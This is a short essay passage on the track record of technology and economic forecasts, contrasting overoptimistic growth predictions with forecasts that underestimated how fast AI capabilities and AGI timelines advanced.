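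Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for extrapolating exponential trends in technology, expected US growth to accelerate after 2002. Computers kept improving very quickly, but the productivity revival ended within a few years. Heinz von Foerster half-jokingly predicted that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

By contrast, forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI's abilities would improve. Wachter and Wachter report that the median forecast for artificial general intelligence on the website Metaculus moved from about 2060 to about 2028 in four years. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. These dates may still prove wrong.

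This record is a reason to distrust forecasts of fast growth based only on better technology and forecasts of slow growth based on today's AI. It is less useful for judging what would happen if machines could do nearly all work, because no earlier technology came close to that. Musk's forecast of 4 per cent growth in 2027 will be an early but partial test, because a further surge in data-centre construction could raise growth by itself.
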